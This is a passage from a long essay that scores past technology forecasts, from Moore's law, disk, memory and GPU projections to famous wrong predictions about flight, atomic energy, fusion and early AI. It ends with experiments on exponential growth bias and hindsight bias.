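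Moore's published curve doubles every year from 32,000 components in 1975 to about a million in 1980, then every two years, which gives about 185 million in 1995. The largest memory chip due that year had about 64 million transistors, an error of −1.5. If he had applied the two-year doubling from the start, he would have forecast 33 million, an error of +1.0. His inside knowledge of products in development turned an under-prediction into an over-prediction. The choice of chip changes the error even more. The Computer History Museum's *1965* gives nearly 5 million transistors for a Pentium of 1995, an error of −5.2 against the published curve. The memory chip is the fair comparison because Moore was forecasting the most complex chips.

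Moore also erred in both directions about wafer size. Around 1960 he argued that manufacturers could not go beyond three-quarters of an inch, because the silicon's quality deteriorated so quickly that no chip would work. By 2006 the industry was using 12-inch wafers, an error of +4.0 doublings. In 1975 he wrote that wafers had grown about as fast as chips and could be expected to keep growing. A colleague at Intel extended that trend and got a 57-inch wafer for 2000, more than two doublings too large.

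Transistor forecasts had an advantage over most forecasts because chipmakers tried to make them come true. Mollick (2006) describes how predictions based on Moore's law became production goals, which reinforced the law. According to Moore, once companies recognised that a new generation of manufacturing arrived every three years, they moved to two years to get ahead of their competitors. The accuracy of Moore's law is therefore weak evidence about forecasts for technologies whose makers have no common schedule.

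### Disks in 2020

Hard disks had a trend of their own, Kryder's law, named after Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. Kryder and Kim (2009), in *After Hard Drives*, assumed that the density of data on a disk would keep growing by about 40 percent a year. They forecast that in 2020 a small drive with two 2.5-inch disks would hold about 14 terabytes (TB, a thousand gigabytes) and cost about $40. The paper's abstract gives 40 TB, but the text has 14, as does the news report by Zyga (2009), *What Comes After Hard Drives?*

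At $40 for 14 TB, a terabyte would cost $2.86. The blog post *Storage prices have sort of stopped dropping* reported a best price of about $19 per terabyte at an online shop in December 2020, so the error was −2.7. A customer could get at most 1 TB for $40 (an error of −3.8), because even the simplest drive has a motor, a casing and electronics to pay for. A drive of the kind Kryder and Kim described, with two 2.5-inch disks, held 2 TB (−2.8).

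Judged by capacity alone, the forecast came true early, since StorageNewsletter dates a 14 TB Toshiba drive to December 2017. But that drive used nine disks of the larger desktop size, and even in 2020 a 14 TB drive cost around $300.

In 2009 a 500-gigabyte drive cost about $100, or $200 per terabyte. The price then fell quickly, by about 19 percent a year over the next eleven years, but the forecast required 32 percent a year. As with clock speed, the trend broke soon after the forecasters had extended it. Rosenthal (2017), an engineer who writes about long-term data storage, dates the slowdown to 2010, before floods in Thailand hit disk factories in 2011. By 2014, about halfway to the forecast's date, disk storage cost more than seven times what the old trend implied. The Register wrote that year that 2.5-inch drives, with 500 to 667 gigabytes per disk, would not reach the capacity forecast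 for 2020.

The slowdown had a physical cause. Rosenthal (2020), in *Storage Media Update*, explains that technologies tend to follow an S-curve, in which progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again near a physical limit. Disk makers had hardly shrunk their bits for about four years and were cutting costs in other ways. They had expected to move to a new S-curve with heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), in which a laser briefly heats each spot so it can store a smaller bit. A Seagate slide from 2008, which Rosenthal (2016) reproduces, shows HAMR replacing the existing technology in 2009 and another method replacing HAMR in 2013. In November 2020 HAMR still had no noticeable effect on the mass market, a timing error of at least +11 years.

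Pessimists were wrong too. Rosenthal had warned since 2012 that storage would get cheaper more slowly, but in 2020 he conceded that manufacturers had kept cutting costs. They continued to do so after 2020. The backup company Backblaze paid an average of $33 per terabyte in 2017 and $14.40 in November 2022, according to StorageNewsletter. The 2022 price was still five times what Kryder and Kim had forecast for 2020.

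They did correctly answer their main question, which was whether any other technology would be cheaper than disks by 2020. They also assumed, rather than predicted, that disks would keep their past growth rate. But Kryder presented the result as a finding about 2020, telling Zyga he was surprised how much cheaper disks would still be, so it is reasonable to judge it as a forecast.

### Flash and working memory

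Although Kryder and Kim were too optimistic about disks, they underestimated flash memory, the chip-based storage in phones and solid-state drives. In 2009 flash cost nearly ten times as much per gigabyte as disk, and they expected it to reach its technical limits before 2020. Manufacturers got round the limit on shrinking memory cells by stacking them, and in November 2020 the chipmaker Micron was shipping flash with 176 layers. Rosenthal quotes an estimate of about $85 per terabyte for such flash, against $27 for disks, which makes flash about three times the price.

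Earlier forecasts of chip memory prices relative to disk prices also missed in both directions. *Magnetoelectronics today and tomorrow*, a Physics Today article from the mid-1990s, reports that enthusiasts had expected memory cards made from chips to match the price of disks by 1995. They missed by a factor of about a hundred (−6.6 doublings). In a later post on the blog of Cadence, a chip-design software company, the analyst Jim Handy expected disks to stay about 20 times cheaper than flash for the next 20 years. By 2020 the ratio was about 3, so flash prices had improved relative to disk prices by 2.7 doublings more than he forecast.

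DRAM, a computer's working memory, stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The largest memory chips went from 16 thousand bits in 1975 to 64 million in 1995, twelve doublings in twenty years. DRAM density now doubles about once a decade, according to *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a review of hardware forecasts by the forum author Veedrac. The capacitor is hard to shrink because it must hold enough charge for the chip to read reliably. Anyone who extended the trend of 1975 to 1995 for another few decades would have over-predicted by many doublings.

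Shop prices for PC memory roughly tripled in the last months of 2025, after manufacturers moved much of their production to the stacked memory that AI chips use and ordinary DRAM became scarce. In December, Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory business. The market research firm TrendForce forecast in January 2026 that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by another 55 to 60 percent that quarter.

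When the price of memory triples, buyers get a third as many bits for their money. That is a loss of 1.6 doublings, which DRAM density takes about sixteen years to gain at its present pace. The chips themselves got no worse during the shortage, so it would not have affected a forecast of density. A forecast of price per bit depends partly on supply and demand, so it can be badly wrong even in a year when the engineering goes to plan.

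### Graphics processors and their predicted ceiling

A graphics processor, or GPU, has thousands of small cores that do the same kind of arithmetic on many numbers at once. Manufacturers designed GPUs to draw images, and AI programs now run on them too. People usually measure their speed in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, which counts arithmetic operations on numbers that can have a fractional part.

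Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts when this speed will stop growing. Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It began with 21 features of the chips and reduced them to two, the number of cores and the "process size". Process size is the label of a manufacturing generation, such as 5 nanometres, and no longer measures any one part of the transistor. The fitted equation is approximately

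log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size in nanometres)

Doubling the cores therefore multiplies speed by about 1.9, and halving the process size multiplies it by about 1.3. Epoch then extended the historical trends in both features until each reached a limit. The absolute limit for process size is 0.7 nanometres, not much more than the width of a silicon atom, and most of the values Epoch considers likely are below 3 nanometres. Once process size reaches its limit, designers can add cores only by building each from fewer transistors. Epoch limits this too, based on the cores with the fewest transistors in its data. It ran the projection 1,000 times with different limits and growth rates. The median run reaches the process-size limit in 2030 and the transistors-per-core limit in 2033. Epoch expects progress to end between about 2027 and 2035, at between 10¹⁴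 and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (100 to 1,000 trillion).

These figures are for FP32, a format that stores each number in 32 bits. They exclude tensor cores, special circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers, usually in shorter formats. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a consumer card released in January 2025, reaches about 105 trillion FLOP/s in FP32, since it has 21,760 cores that each do two operations per cycle at up to 2.41 GHz. Nvidia also advertises 3,352 trillion "AI" operations per second for the card, but that figure is for 4-bit arithmetic on tensor cores and applies only when half the values are zero and the chip can skip them. It is about three times Epoch's ceiling, but the ceiling is for FP32, and the card's FP32 speed is only just at the bottom of Epoch's range.

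Epoch's estimate that the speed of top GPUs doubles every 2.69 years has fit well so far. Nvidia's RTX 3090 reached about 36 trillion FLOP/s in September 2020. Growth at that rate would give about 109 trillion by January 2025, and the RTX 5090 is within 4 percent of that. Epoch's equation is less accurate, giving about 60 trillion for a card with the RTX 5090's cores and process size (+0.8). That is too low partly because top cards tend to beat the average, and partly because clock speed rose from about 1.7 GHz on the RTX 3090 to 2.4 GHz on the RTX 5090. Epoch had left clock speed out of the model after it had barely risen for years.

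AMD's MI300X, a data-centre chip from December 2023, reached 163 trillion FLOP/s in FP32, about twice the trend. It stacks processor dies on top of other dies, a method that Epoch's model explicitly excludes. Its 2025 successor, the MI355X, is slightly slower in FP32, at 157 trillion, but much faster in the short formats that AI programs use. Designers are using their extra transistors for things other than FP32. FP32 speed could therefore level off around the predicted date because few customers want more of it, and the forecast would look correct even though the size of atoms had not caused the levelling off.

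### Four years of transistor scaling, graded by the forecaster

In an essay of late 2021, Veedrac argued that computer hardware still had plenty of room to improve, and he later reviewed the essay himself. Many of his grades are unfavourable, which eases the concern that a forecaster may grade his own work leniently. He had called transistor scaling "surprisingly robust", but four years later the densest chips on sale had only about 35 percent more transistors per square millimetre than Apple's M1 of 2020. That is 0.4 doublings in about five years, whereas a doubling every two years would give 2.5.

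The main obstacle was SRAM, the fast memory built into the processor chip. In one of the 3-nanometre processes at the manufacturer TSMC, an SRAM cell was the same size as in the previous 5-nanometre process. The next generation was expected to bring a gain of just under 20 percent. Veedrac writes that he should have noticed how serious this problem would become.

Veedrac was also too hopeful about new kinds of memory, of which about ten had looked promising in 2021. Little has been heard of most of them since. He thinks he overestimated how much it helps to have ten candidates when inventions of this kind so rarely reach the market. He was too pessimistic about DRAM, since even a doubling per decade was more than he had expected. The *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems*, which succeeded the ITRS, had moved one target for the spacing of wires from 2028 to 2033. He leaves open whether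 this is a failure, because manufacturers had found other ways to fit more on a chip, such as moving the power supply to its back, and so had less need for finer wires.

Meanwhile the speed of AI chips had risen by what Veedrac calls an "absurd amount", because designers filled them with circuits specialised for multiplying blocks of numbers. Energy efficiency improved more slowly. A commenter, Jacob Cannell, had given a 65 percent chance that chips would do about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10 percent chance of a hundred times as many. Veedrac had said he was more pessimistic. By late 2025 the gain was about 2.9-fold in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, which would lead to a gain of about eightfold by 2028. This estimate came from the AI model Claude, and Veedrac does not claim to have checked it.

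### Computing per $1,000

Two well-known forecasts from the late 1990s concern how much computing people can buy for a fixed sum. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and extrapolated from past trends that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s. Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by 2019. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* he gave a date of about 2023. Both are forecasts of hardware, so they are relevant here even if the estimates for the brain are wrong.

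Adjusted for inflation, $1,000 in the late 1990s equals about $1,900 in 2025, close to the RTX 5090's list price of $1,999. Shops have often charged more, and a buyer who pays double gets half the computing power per dollar, which is one doubling fewer. The table scores the card and, for comparison, a sixteen-core processor whose cores each run at 5 GHz and complete four instructions per cycle.

| Measure | Operations per second | Error against Moravec | Error against Kurzweil |
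|---|---|---|---|
| 16-core processor, ordinary instructions | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | −8.3 | −15.9 |
| RTX 5090, FP32 | 1.05 × 10¹⁴ | +0.1 | −7.6 |
| RTX 5090, 4-bit, skipping zeros | 3.35 × 10¹⁵ | +5.1 | −2.6 |

The processor and the card fit in the same PC, which can fall short of Moravec's forecast by a factor of 300 or exceed it by a factor of more than 30, depending on which of the two is measured. They differ this much because designers turned to parallel circuits once clock speeds stopped rising, and short number formats let them fit far more of these circuits on a chip. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes less than a third of the energy of multiplying two 32-bit ones and needs a much smaller circuit. A program gains from this only if it can divide its work into thousands of equal parts and use less precise numbers, which AI programs often can but much ordinary software cannot.

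Moving data limits the gain further. Fetching a number from memory outside the chip can take several hundred times the energy of a 32-bit multiplication, and memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. A program that constantly fetches new data may run at a small fraction of the processor's advertised speed.

Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, describes how people extended a claim about the cost of manufacturing chips into claims about processor performance and the economics of computing. Each extension changes what counts as a success. Moravec specified a unit, MIPS, which at the time meant ordinary instructions on an ordinary processor. His forecast was far too optimistic by that measure, and is right only if arithmetic on a graphics card also counts. Kurzweil's "calculations" could mean any of the three measures in the table, but his forecast was too high by all of them,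 even allowing the hardware two to six extra years.

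## Famous wrong predictions, and experiments on how people judge fast growth

Some hardware forecasts were too optimistic and others too cautious, yet many people are sure that predictions of technology are usually too cautious. They often cite a story about an expert who called something impossible shortly before somebody did it. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected many of these stories in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). A website republished abridged versions of two chapters from the book as *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) and *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017).

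### Clarke's two kinds of failure

Clarke sorted bad predictions by their cause. In a "failure of nerve", the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot accept the conclusion they point to. In a "failure of imagination", the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for important facts that nobody has discovered yet. Clarke thought failures of nerve were more common.

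Most of Clarke's examples of failed nerve come from flight. Around the time the Wright brothers were fitting an engine to a pair of wings, the astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air. In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would need to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke puts the correct figure for the rockets of his day at about one ton. Lower weight counts as progress, so Campbell's signed error is about +20 doublings, larger than any of the hardware errors. His mathematics was sound, but he assumed a wasteful route and an acceleration so low that the rocket burned most of its fuel overcoming gravity near the ground.

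William Pickering, also an astronomer, made a subtler mistake a few years after the first flights. A 30-horsepower aeroplane could then reach 40 miles an hour. The power needed rises with the cube of the speed, so 100 miles an hour would take 30 × 2.5³, or about 470 horsepower. Pickering concluded that "with our present devices" aeroplanes had no hope of racing against trains or cars. He was right about the devices he knew, but engineers built better ones, and aeroplanes were flying at 400 miles an hour before he died in 1938.

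Clarke cites the philosopher Auguste Comte as an example of failed imagination. Comte wrote in 1835 that we could never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Astronomers later learned it with the spectroscope, which splits starlight into its colours and reveals the pattern that each element leaves. Clarke did not blame Comte, because he thought nobody could have imagined the instrument.

From such cases Clarke drew his First Law, which holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call it impossible. He added that too much imagination is "much rarer than too little", but he supported this with examples, not a count. The law also succeeds partly because of its wording, since a single success refutes a claim that something is impossible, but no delay can refute a claim that it is possible. The examples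 are also vague about dates. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American war research, told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible for many years". The Soviet Union flew one twelve years later, in 1957, so whether Bush was wrong depends on what counts as "many years".

When Clarke gave dates for his own forecasts, he was not always too cautious. In a chart in the same book, he forecast that people would colonise other planets by about 2000.

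### Flight and atomic energy

Two of the best-documented under-predictions came from leading experts in their fields. In a November 1908 speech in Paris, reproduced in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, Wilbur Wright said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years. The brothers flew in 1903, so if he remembered correctly, his timing error was −48 years.

However, Wilbur was recalling a private conversation after seven years, and a bigger mistake made a better story. The blog post *It was encouraging to learn that the work of predecessors* quotes a passage in which Fred Kelly, the brothers' biographer, puts the figure at a thousand years. In both versions, Wilbur was speaking in a year of disappointing glider trials, and he went on building gliders, so he may have been expressing his mood more than a considered estimate. Still, 50 years was not an eccentric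 figure. H. G. Wells wrote in *Anticipations* (1901) that a successful aeroplane would fly "very probably before 1950". That wording allows for a flight in 1903, but it suggests that a wait of decades would not have surprised him.

Wilbur also told his Paris audience that the shock had made him avoid all predictions ever since. Yet in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter of 1 January 1908, he held to his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He also recalled that three of his rivals had predicted two years earlier that someone in France would surpass the Wrights within three months, which in his view nobody had yet done. Well-informed people in early aviation therefore over-predicted progress too, but those predictions are much less famous.

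Twenty years after the first flight, Orville Wright made a claim much like the one about the 5 GHz processor. In a radio message quoted by Today in Science History, he said that not even the "wildest stretch of the imagination" would have led the brothers to believe that thousands of aeroplanes would be fighting in the air within fifteen years. He may well have been right about himself and Wilbur. But he cited no forecast from 1903 that we could check, and by 1908 H. G. Wells had published a novel about a war between fleets of aircraft.

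The physicist Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, is Clarke's other main example of failed imagination. At a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, he warned those who hoped to get power from splitting atoms that "such expectations are the merest moonshine", according to the journal Nature's report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933). The sentence is the reporter's summary, but Rutherford probably did say "moonshine", since the word also appears in a news cable in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933). Nine years later, in December 1942, physicists in Chicago started the first nuclear chain reaction.

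Rutherford was right about the experiments he was discussing, in which John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton fired protons at lithium. When a lithium nucleus captures a proton, it splits in two and releases about 17 million electronvolts, far more than the proton's own half a million or so. But only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus, so the beam used roughly three million times as much energy as the reactions released. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, compares the idea of getting power this way to fuelling an engine with antimatter made at a particle accelerator. It also cites the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford understood the prospects better than his remark suggests.

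According to Europhysics News (2011), the remark holds for single reactions but not for a chain reaction. A uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits, and these can split other nuclei, so the process needs no beam to keep it going. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction in September 1933, after reading a newspaper report of Rutherford's speech, but he did not know which element would sustain one. Chemists found the first evidence that uranium splits in 1938. A forecaster in 1933 could therefore have called atomic power conceivable but had little basis for predicting when it would arrive.

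### "Five computers" and "640K"

Two popular examples from computing are much less reliable. The first is a remark supposedly made in 1943 by Thomas Watson of IBM, that there was a world market for about five computers. The IEEE Computer Society's biography of the elder Watson calls it "probably apocryphal". Fred Shapiro, editor of the *Yale Book of Quotations*, wrote in *Our Daily Bleg* that he had found no record of it before a 1981 book of misguided predictions.

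IBM says people misunderstood a remark the younger Watson made to shareholders in April 1953. The company had taken its plan for one machine, the 701, to about 20 possible customers. It expected five orders and got 18. IBM still under-predicted, by +1.8 doublings, but the prediction was about orders from one sales trip, not the world's demand for computers.

The second is Bill Gates's supposed remark that "640K ought to be enough for anybody", about the 640-kilobyte memory limit of the first IBM PCs. Gates has denied saying it, according to ABC News' *The Quotable Bill Gates* (2008). Shapiro, in *Quote*, a message to a mailing list, traces the idea to a 1985 editorial in the magazine InfoWorld, which quotes Gates as saying that when Microsoft set the limit, "we thought nobody would ever need that much memory". The editorial gives no source for the quotation.

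Better evidence comes from a talk Gates gave in 1989, which is recorded on the University of Waterloo Computer Science Club's *Tech Talks* page. The question-and-answer page *Did Bill Gates say 640K ought to be enough for everyone* quotes him as saying that in 1981 he felt he was providing "enough freedom for 10 years". He added that people began to find the limit a real problem after only about six years, which is a timing error of −4 years. Earlier machines had 64K, so the 640K limit allowed for tenfold growth, or 3.3 doublings. Gates had in effect expected needs to double every three years, but they doubled about every 1.8 years.

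Ghory (2007) quotes a 1996 interview in which Gates gave a different account, saying that Microsoft had known 640K would be adequate "for only four or five years".

### Forecasts that came too early

Atomic energy also led to a famous over-prediction. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter", but households still pay by the meter. His defenders have argued that he meant fusion, which joins light nuclei, rather than fission, which splits heavy ones. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, rejects this in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*. He found no sign of fusion in Strauss's papers. When radio interviewers asked Strauss a few days later about commercial power from fission reactors, he said that such cheap electricity might be "close at hand" and that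 he hoped to live to see it (he died in 1974).

The power industry did not share Strauss's view at the time. The trade magazine Electrical World called the idea a "delusion", and the head of an electricity company in Cleveland called it a "myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were free, customers would still have to pay for the power station and the wires. Strauss had also told his audience that he was speaking for himself. His error, like Newcomb's, is therefore weak evidence of what experts in general expected.

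Fusion provides better evidence, because scientists put numbers on their expectations. A booklet from the UN's nuclear agency (IAEA, 2008) recounts the early forecasts. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In 1958 Cockcroft agreed with a colleague that it might well take ten years to reach break-even, the point where fusion yields as much energy as is put in. He thought it would take at least ten more to learn whether an economic power station was feasible. Time magazine reported that year that nearly all the scientists at a Geneva conference thought practical fusion power was many years off, so Bhabha's optimism was not typical.

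In December 2022, 54 years after Cockcroft's date, an American laboratory finally got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered to the fuel, but the lasers had drawn far more energy from the grid than the reaction produced. According to *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*, David Rose told Science News in 1968 that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that, or by 2003 at the latest. Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* describes fusion as still confined to laboratory experiments.

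Bhabha's reasoning resembles the argument about processors. He admitted that the technical problems were formidable, but pointed out that the first fission reactor was less than fifteen years old, suggesting that after one recent astonishing achievement, another would probably follow soon. P. E. Cleator had argued similarly in a 1930s book on space travel, reminding readers that people had once thought aeroplanes impossible. The astronomer Richard Woolley reviewed the book for Nature and called the analogy misleading. Cleator was right about space flight, but Bhabha was wrong about the date of fusion. Edward Teller also used the analogy with flight, but he compared fusion in 1958 with flying a century earlier, which implied a long wait. A past surprise can make a new technology look more plausible without indicating when it will arrive.

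Some early forecasts about artificial intelligence were too optimistic. In a 1957 speech, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, if the rules allowed it to compete, and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2026 there is still much physical work that machines cannot do.

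How far predictions about driverless cars missed depends on what the forecaster promised. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said only that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. He was about three years out, because Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened rides with no human driver to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, made a stronger prediction in 2016, that self-driving cars would provide the majority of Lyft's rides within five years. By 2021 they provided almost none. Ford promised to have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in a ride-hailing service by 2021, but in 2022 it stopped funding the company that was developing the technology.

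| Forecast | Due by | Happened | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright, 1901, as he recalled it: powered flight | 1951 | 1903 | −48 years |
| Gates, 1981, as he recalled it: 640K becomes too little | 1991 | about 1987 | −4 years |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer beats chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | +30 years |
| Cockcroft, 1958: fusion break-even | 1968 | 2022 | +54 years |
| Simon, 1965: machines can do any human work | 1985 | not by 2026 | at least +41 years |
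| Rose, 1968: fusion power in the grid | 2003 | not by 2026 | at least +23 years |
| Brin, 2012: driverless cars for ordinary people | 2017 | 2020 | +3 years |

The average of the last column would be misleading. Something expected in ten years can arrive at most ten years early but any number of years late, so averages of timing errors lean towards over-prediction even when forecasters are early as often as late. The table also cannot include people who under-predicted by saying "never" or calling something impossible, because they gave no date.

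### Amara's saying

Some people reconcile the two kinds of story with a saying they attribute to Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. The saying is that we tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, much as Kurzweil wrote. Fusion and driverless cars are examples of short-run overestimates.

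There seems to be no direct test of the saying as Amara put it, and "effect" has no unit. A fair test would take one forecaster's predictions of the same quantity at several horizons and check whether they were too high at short horizons and too low at long ones.

Three sets of clock-speed forecasts allow a rough version of this test, and none follows Amara's pattern. The Intel team's 1989 forecasts were too low at both horizons, and the 2001 roadmap's were too high throughout. Intel's 1996 forecasts were too low after four years and too high after fifteen, the reverse of that pattern. Three sets are too few to reject the saying, and large collections of scored forecasts can test it better.

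### How success distorts the sample

The stories people tell about technology are not a random sample. Suppose 100 technologies each have a recorded forecast, and 50 did better than forecast while 50 did worse, so forecasters as a group showed no tendency to predict too much or too little. Suppose also that 40 of the 50 that did better are in every shop today, compared with 10 of the 50 that did worse.

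| | Beat the forecast | Fell short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every shop | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not in every shop | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| All technologies | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Someone who looks only at what the shops sell will find that forecasters were too cautious in 40 cases out of 50, or 80 percent. The true figure is 50 percent. If *u* is the true share of under-predictions, and *a* and *b* are the chances that an under-predicted and an over-predicted technology reach the shops, then

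apparent share = *ua* ÷ (*ua* + (1 − *u*)*b*)

In the example, where *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.2, forecasters who were too optimistic 70 percent of the time would still look too cautious for 63 percent of the technologies that reached the shops. The distortion also works in reverse. Someone who collects broken promises, such as flying cars, is choosing from the technologies that never reached the shops, and 80 percent of the forecasts for those were too optimistic.

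These figures are invented, and the real values of *a* and *b* are unknown. Some technologies also go on sale after falling short of forecasts. The 5 GHz processor belongs with those 10, although people cite it as if it were one of the 40.

Quotations are also a biased sample, because a claim that something is impossible makes a good anecdote only if somebody later does it. Scientists have correctly dismissed perpetual motion machines for centuries, so their remarks do not appear in books of foolish predictions. Clarke's First Law would look much weaker if he had counted these correct dismissals.

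### Experiments on growing series

In an experiment, the psychologist knows the right answer and counts every participant's reply, so predictions are included whether or not they are right. The classic study of this kind is Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria's *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975). In one task, they showed people an invented pollution index with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked them to estimate intuitively what it would be five years later.

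Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index should reach about 22,000. Someone who added the last year's increase of 93 five times would get 613, an error of +5.2 doublings. Across the series tested, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value, an error of more than +3.3 doublings. Participants made the same kind of error with graphs as with lists of numbers, and faster growth made it worse. Explaining exponential growth to them did not help, and people who dealt with growth processes in their daily lives did no better. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found that showing more data points did not improve the estimates either.

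Computer hardware grows more slowly than that index. A quantity that doubles every two years multiplies by only about 1.4 each year, so the bias should be smaller over the same number of years, but it could still be large over a decade. A person who added the latest year's gain ten times would expect the quantity to reach about 4 times its present size, but it would actually reach 32 times, an error of +3.0.

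Later studies found exponential growth bias outside the laboratory. In surveys of American households, Stango and Zinman (2009) found that those with more of the bias borrowed more and saved less. Levy and Tasoff (2016) paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers to questions about compound growth, and estimated that about a third of them ignored compounding completely. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that 210 Americans perceived the spread of the coronavirus as roughly linear. In two other experiments, with 732 and 503 people, instructions to avoid the bias raised participants' estimates. This differs from the 1975 result, perhaps because the later instructions were better or the participants had more reason to care.

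Exponential growth bias can explain doubts about a 5 GHz processor only if we go back far enough. PC chips ran at 5 MHz in 1979 and 66 MHz in 1993, a gain of about 4.4 MHz a year. Someone in 1993 who projected the same yearly gain would have expected roughly 150 MHz in 2013 and would have found 5 GHz absurd. But by 2003 chips had reached 3.2 GHz, a gain of about 3.1 GHz in ten years, and adding the same amount again gives 6.3 GHz for 2013. Someone in 2003 who ignored compounding would therefore have expected a faster chip than the one AMD announced, so the bias cannot explain why anyone would have thought 5 GHz impossible ten years before it went on sale.

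### Experiments on hindsight

People usually judge that something "would have seemed impossible" only after it has happened. Baruch Fischhoff studied such judgements in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave students a short account of a little-known 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Groups of about twenty estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account. Fischhoff also told some groups which outcome had supposedly occurred, and gave different groups different answers.

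Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. A Gurkha victory was given 21 percent by students who did not know the result and 38 percent by those told that the Gurkhas had won. In further experiments, participants who knew the outcome tried to answer as they, or other students, would have without knowing it. They still overestimated how well they or the others would have foreseen it.

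Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth (1975) asked Israeli students how likely various outcomes were. When the students later tried to recall their answers, most overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies of hindsight bias and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is moderate and far from universal.

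Standard hindsight bias makes outcomes look more foreseeable than they were. This weakens the suspicion that people exaggerate their past surprise, because someone with this bias should say "I expected that" more often than "I would never have believed it". Gates's recollections fit the pattern. In 1989 he remembered expecting 640K to last ten years, and in 1996 he remembered expecting four or five, which is closer to what happened. But by then he was also defending his reputation, which may explain the change instead. Clarke had noticed the same tendency in opponents of space flight, who switched very quickly from "It's impossible" to "I said it could be done all the time".

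The bias also affects how readers judge old forecasts. If they overestimate what others could have known, they will judge Newcomb and Rutherford too harshly. Clarke wrote that early critics of aviation refused to face facts "which now seem obvious". Some of those facts may have become obvious only after aeroplanes flew. If so, the critics' apparent failure of nerve was an ordinary mistake made under uncertainty.

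Very surprising outcomes may have the opposite effect. Mazursky and Ofir (1990) found that after some highly unexpected results, people rated them as less foreseeable than others had beforehand. A person astonished by a new technology might therefore exaggerate how impossible it once seemed. Other researchers have found ordinary hindsight bias even with surprising results, so this reversal is less well established. A processor 1.6 times as fast as the best one of ten years earlier probably would not surprise anyone enough to cause it.

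Many people who make the claim are imagining, not remembering, how someone in the past would have reacted, usually someone who did not follow computers. Fischhoff's results suggest that they would credit that person with too much foresight, but he tested short accounts with a list of possible outcomes, not decades of technical change.

### Why engineers may differ

Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants had to judge by intuition, whereas engineers usually plot a trend before they extend it. They often use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. An engineer can then project the growth correctly by extending the line with a ruler, without imagining how it compounds. Moore did this in 1965, and his forecast for 1975 was one doubling too high.

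A logarithmic scale is little help to people who have not learned to read it. Romano and colleagues (2020) showed Americans graphs of coronavirus deaths and asked a basic question about them. About 84 percent of those shown an ordinary scale answered correctly, compared with 41 percent of those shown a logarithmic one. Expertise does not fully prevent errors when people estimate by intuition. Christandl and Fetchenhauer (2009) asked laypeople and experts about the long-run effect of economic growth, and both groups misjudged it.

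Exponential growth bias does not seem to explain even the largest under-prediction of clock speed by experts who calculate. In 1989, Intel's designers forecast 250 MHz for 2000. Intel's fastest PC chips had gone from 5 MHz in 1979 to 33 MHz in 1989, or about 21 percent growth a year. At that rate they would have reached about 260 MHz in 2000, close to the forecast. The forecast was too low because growth then sped up. Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiment used series that followed a fixed formula, so it could not show whether experts tend to miss accelerations more often than slowdowns.

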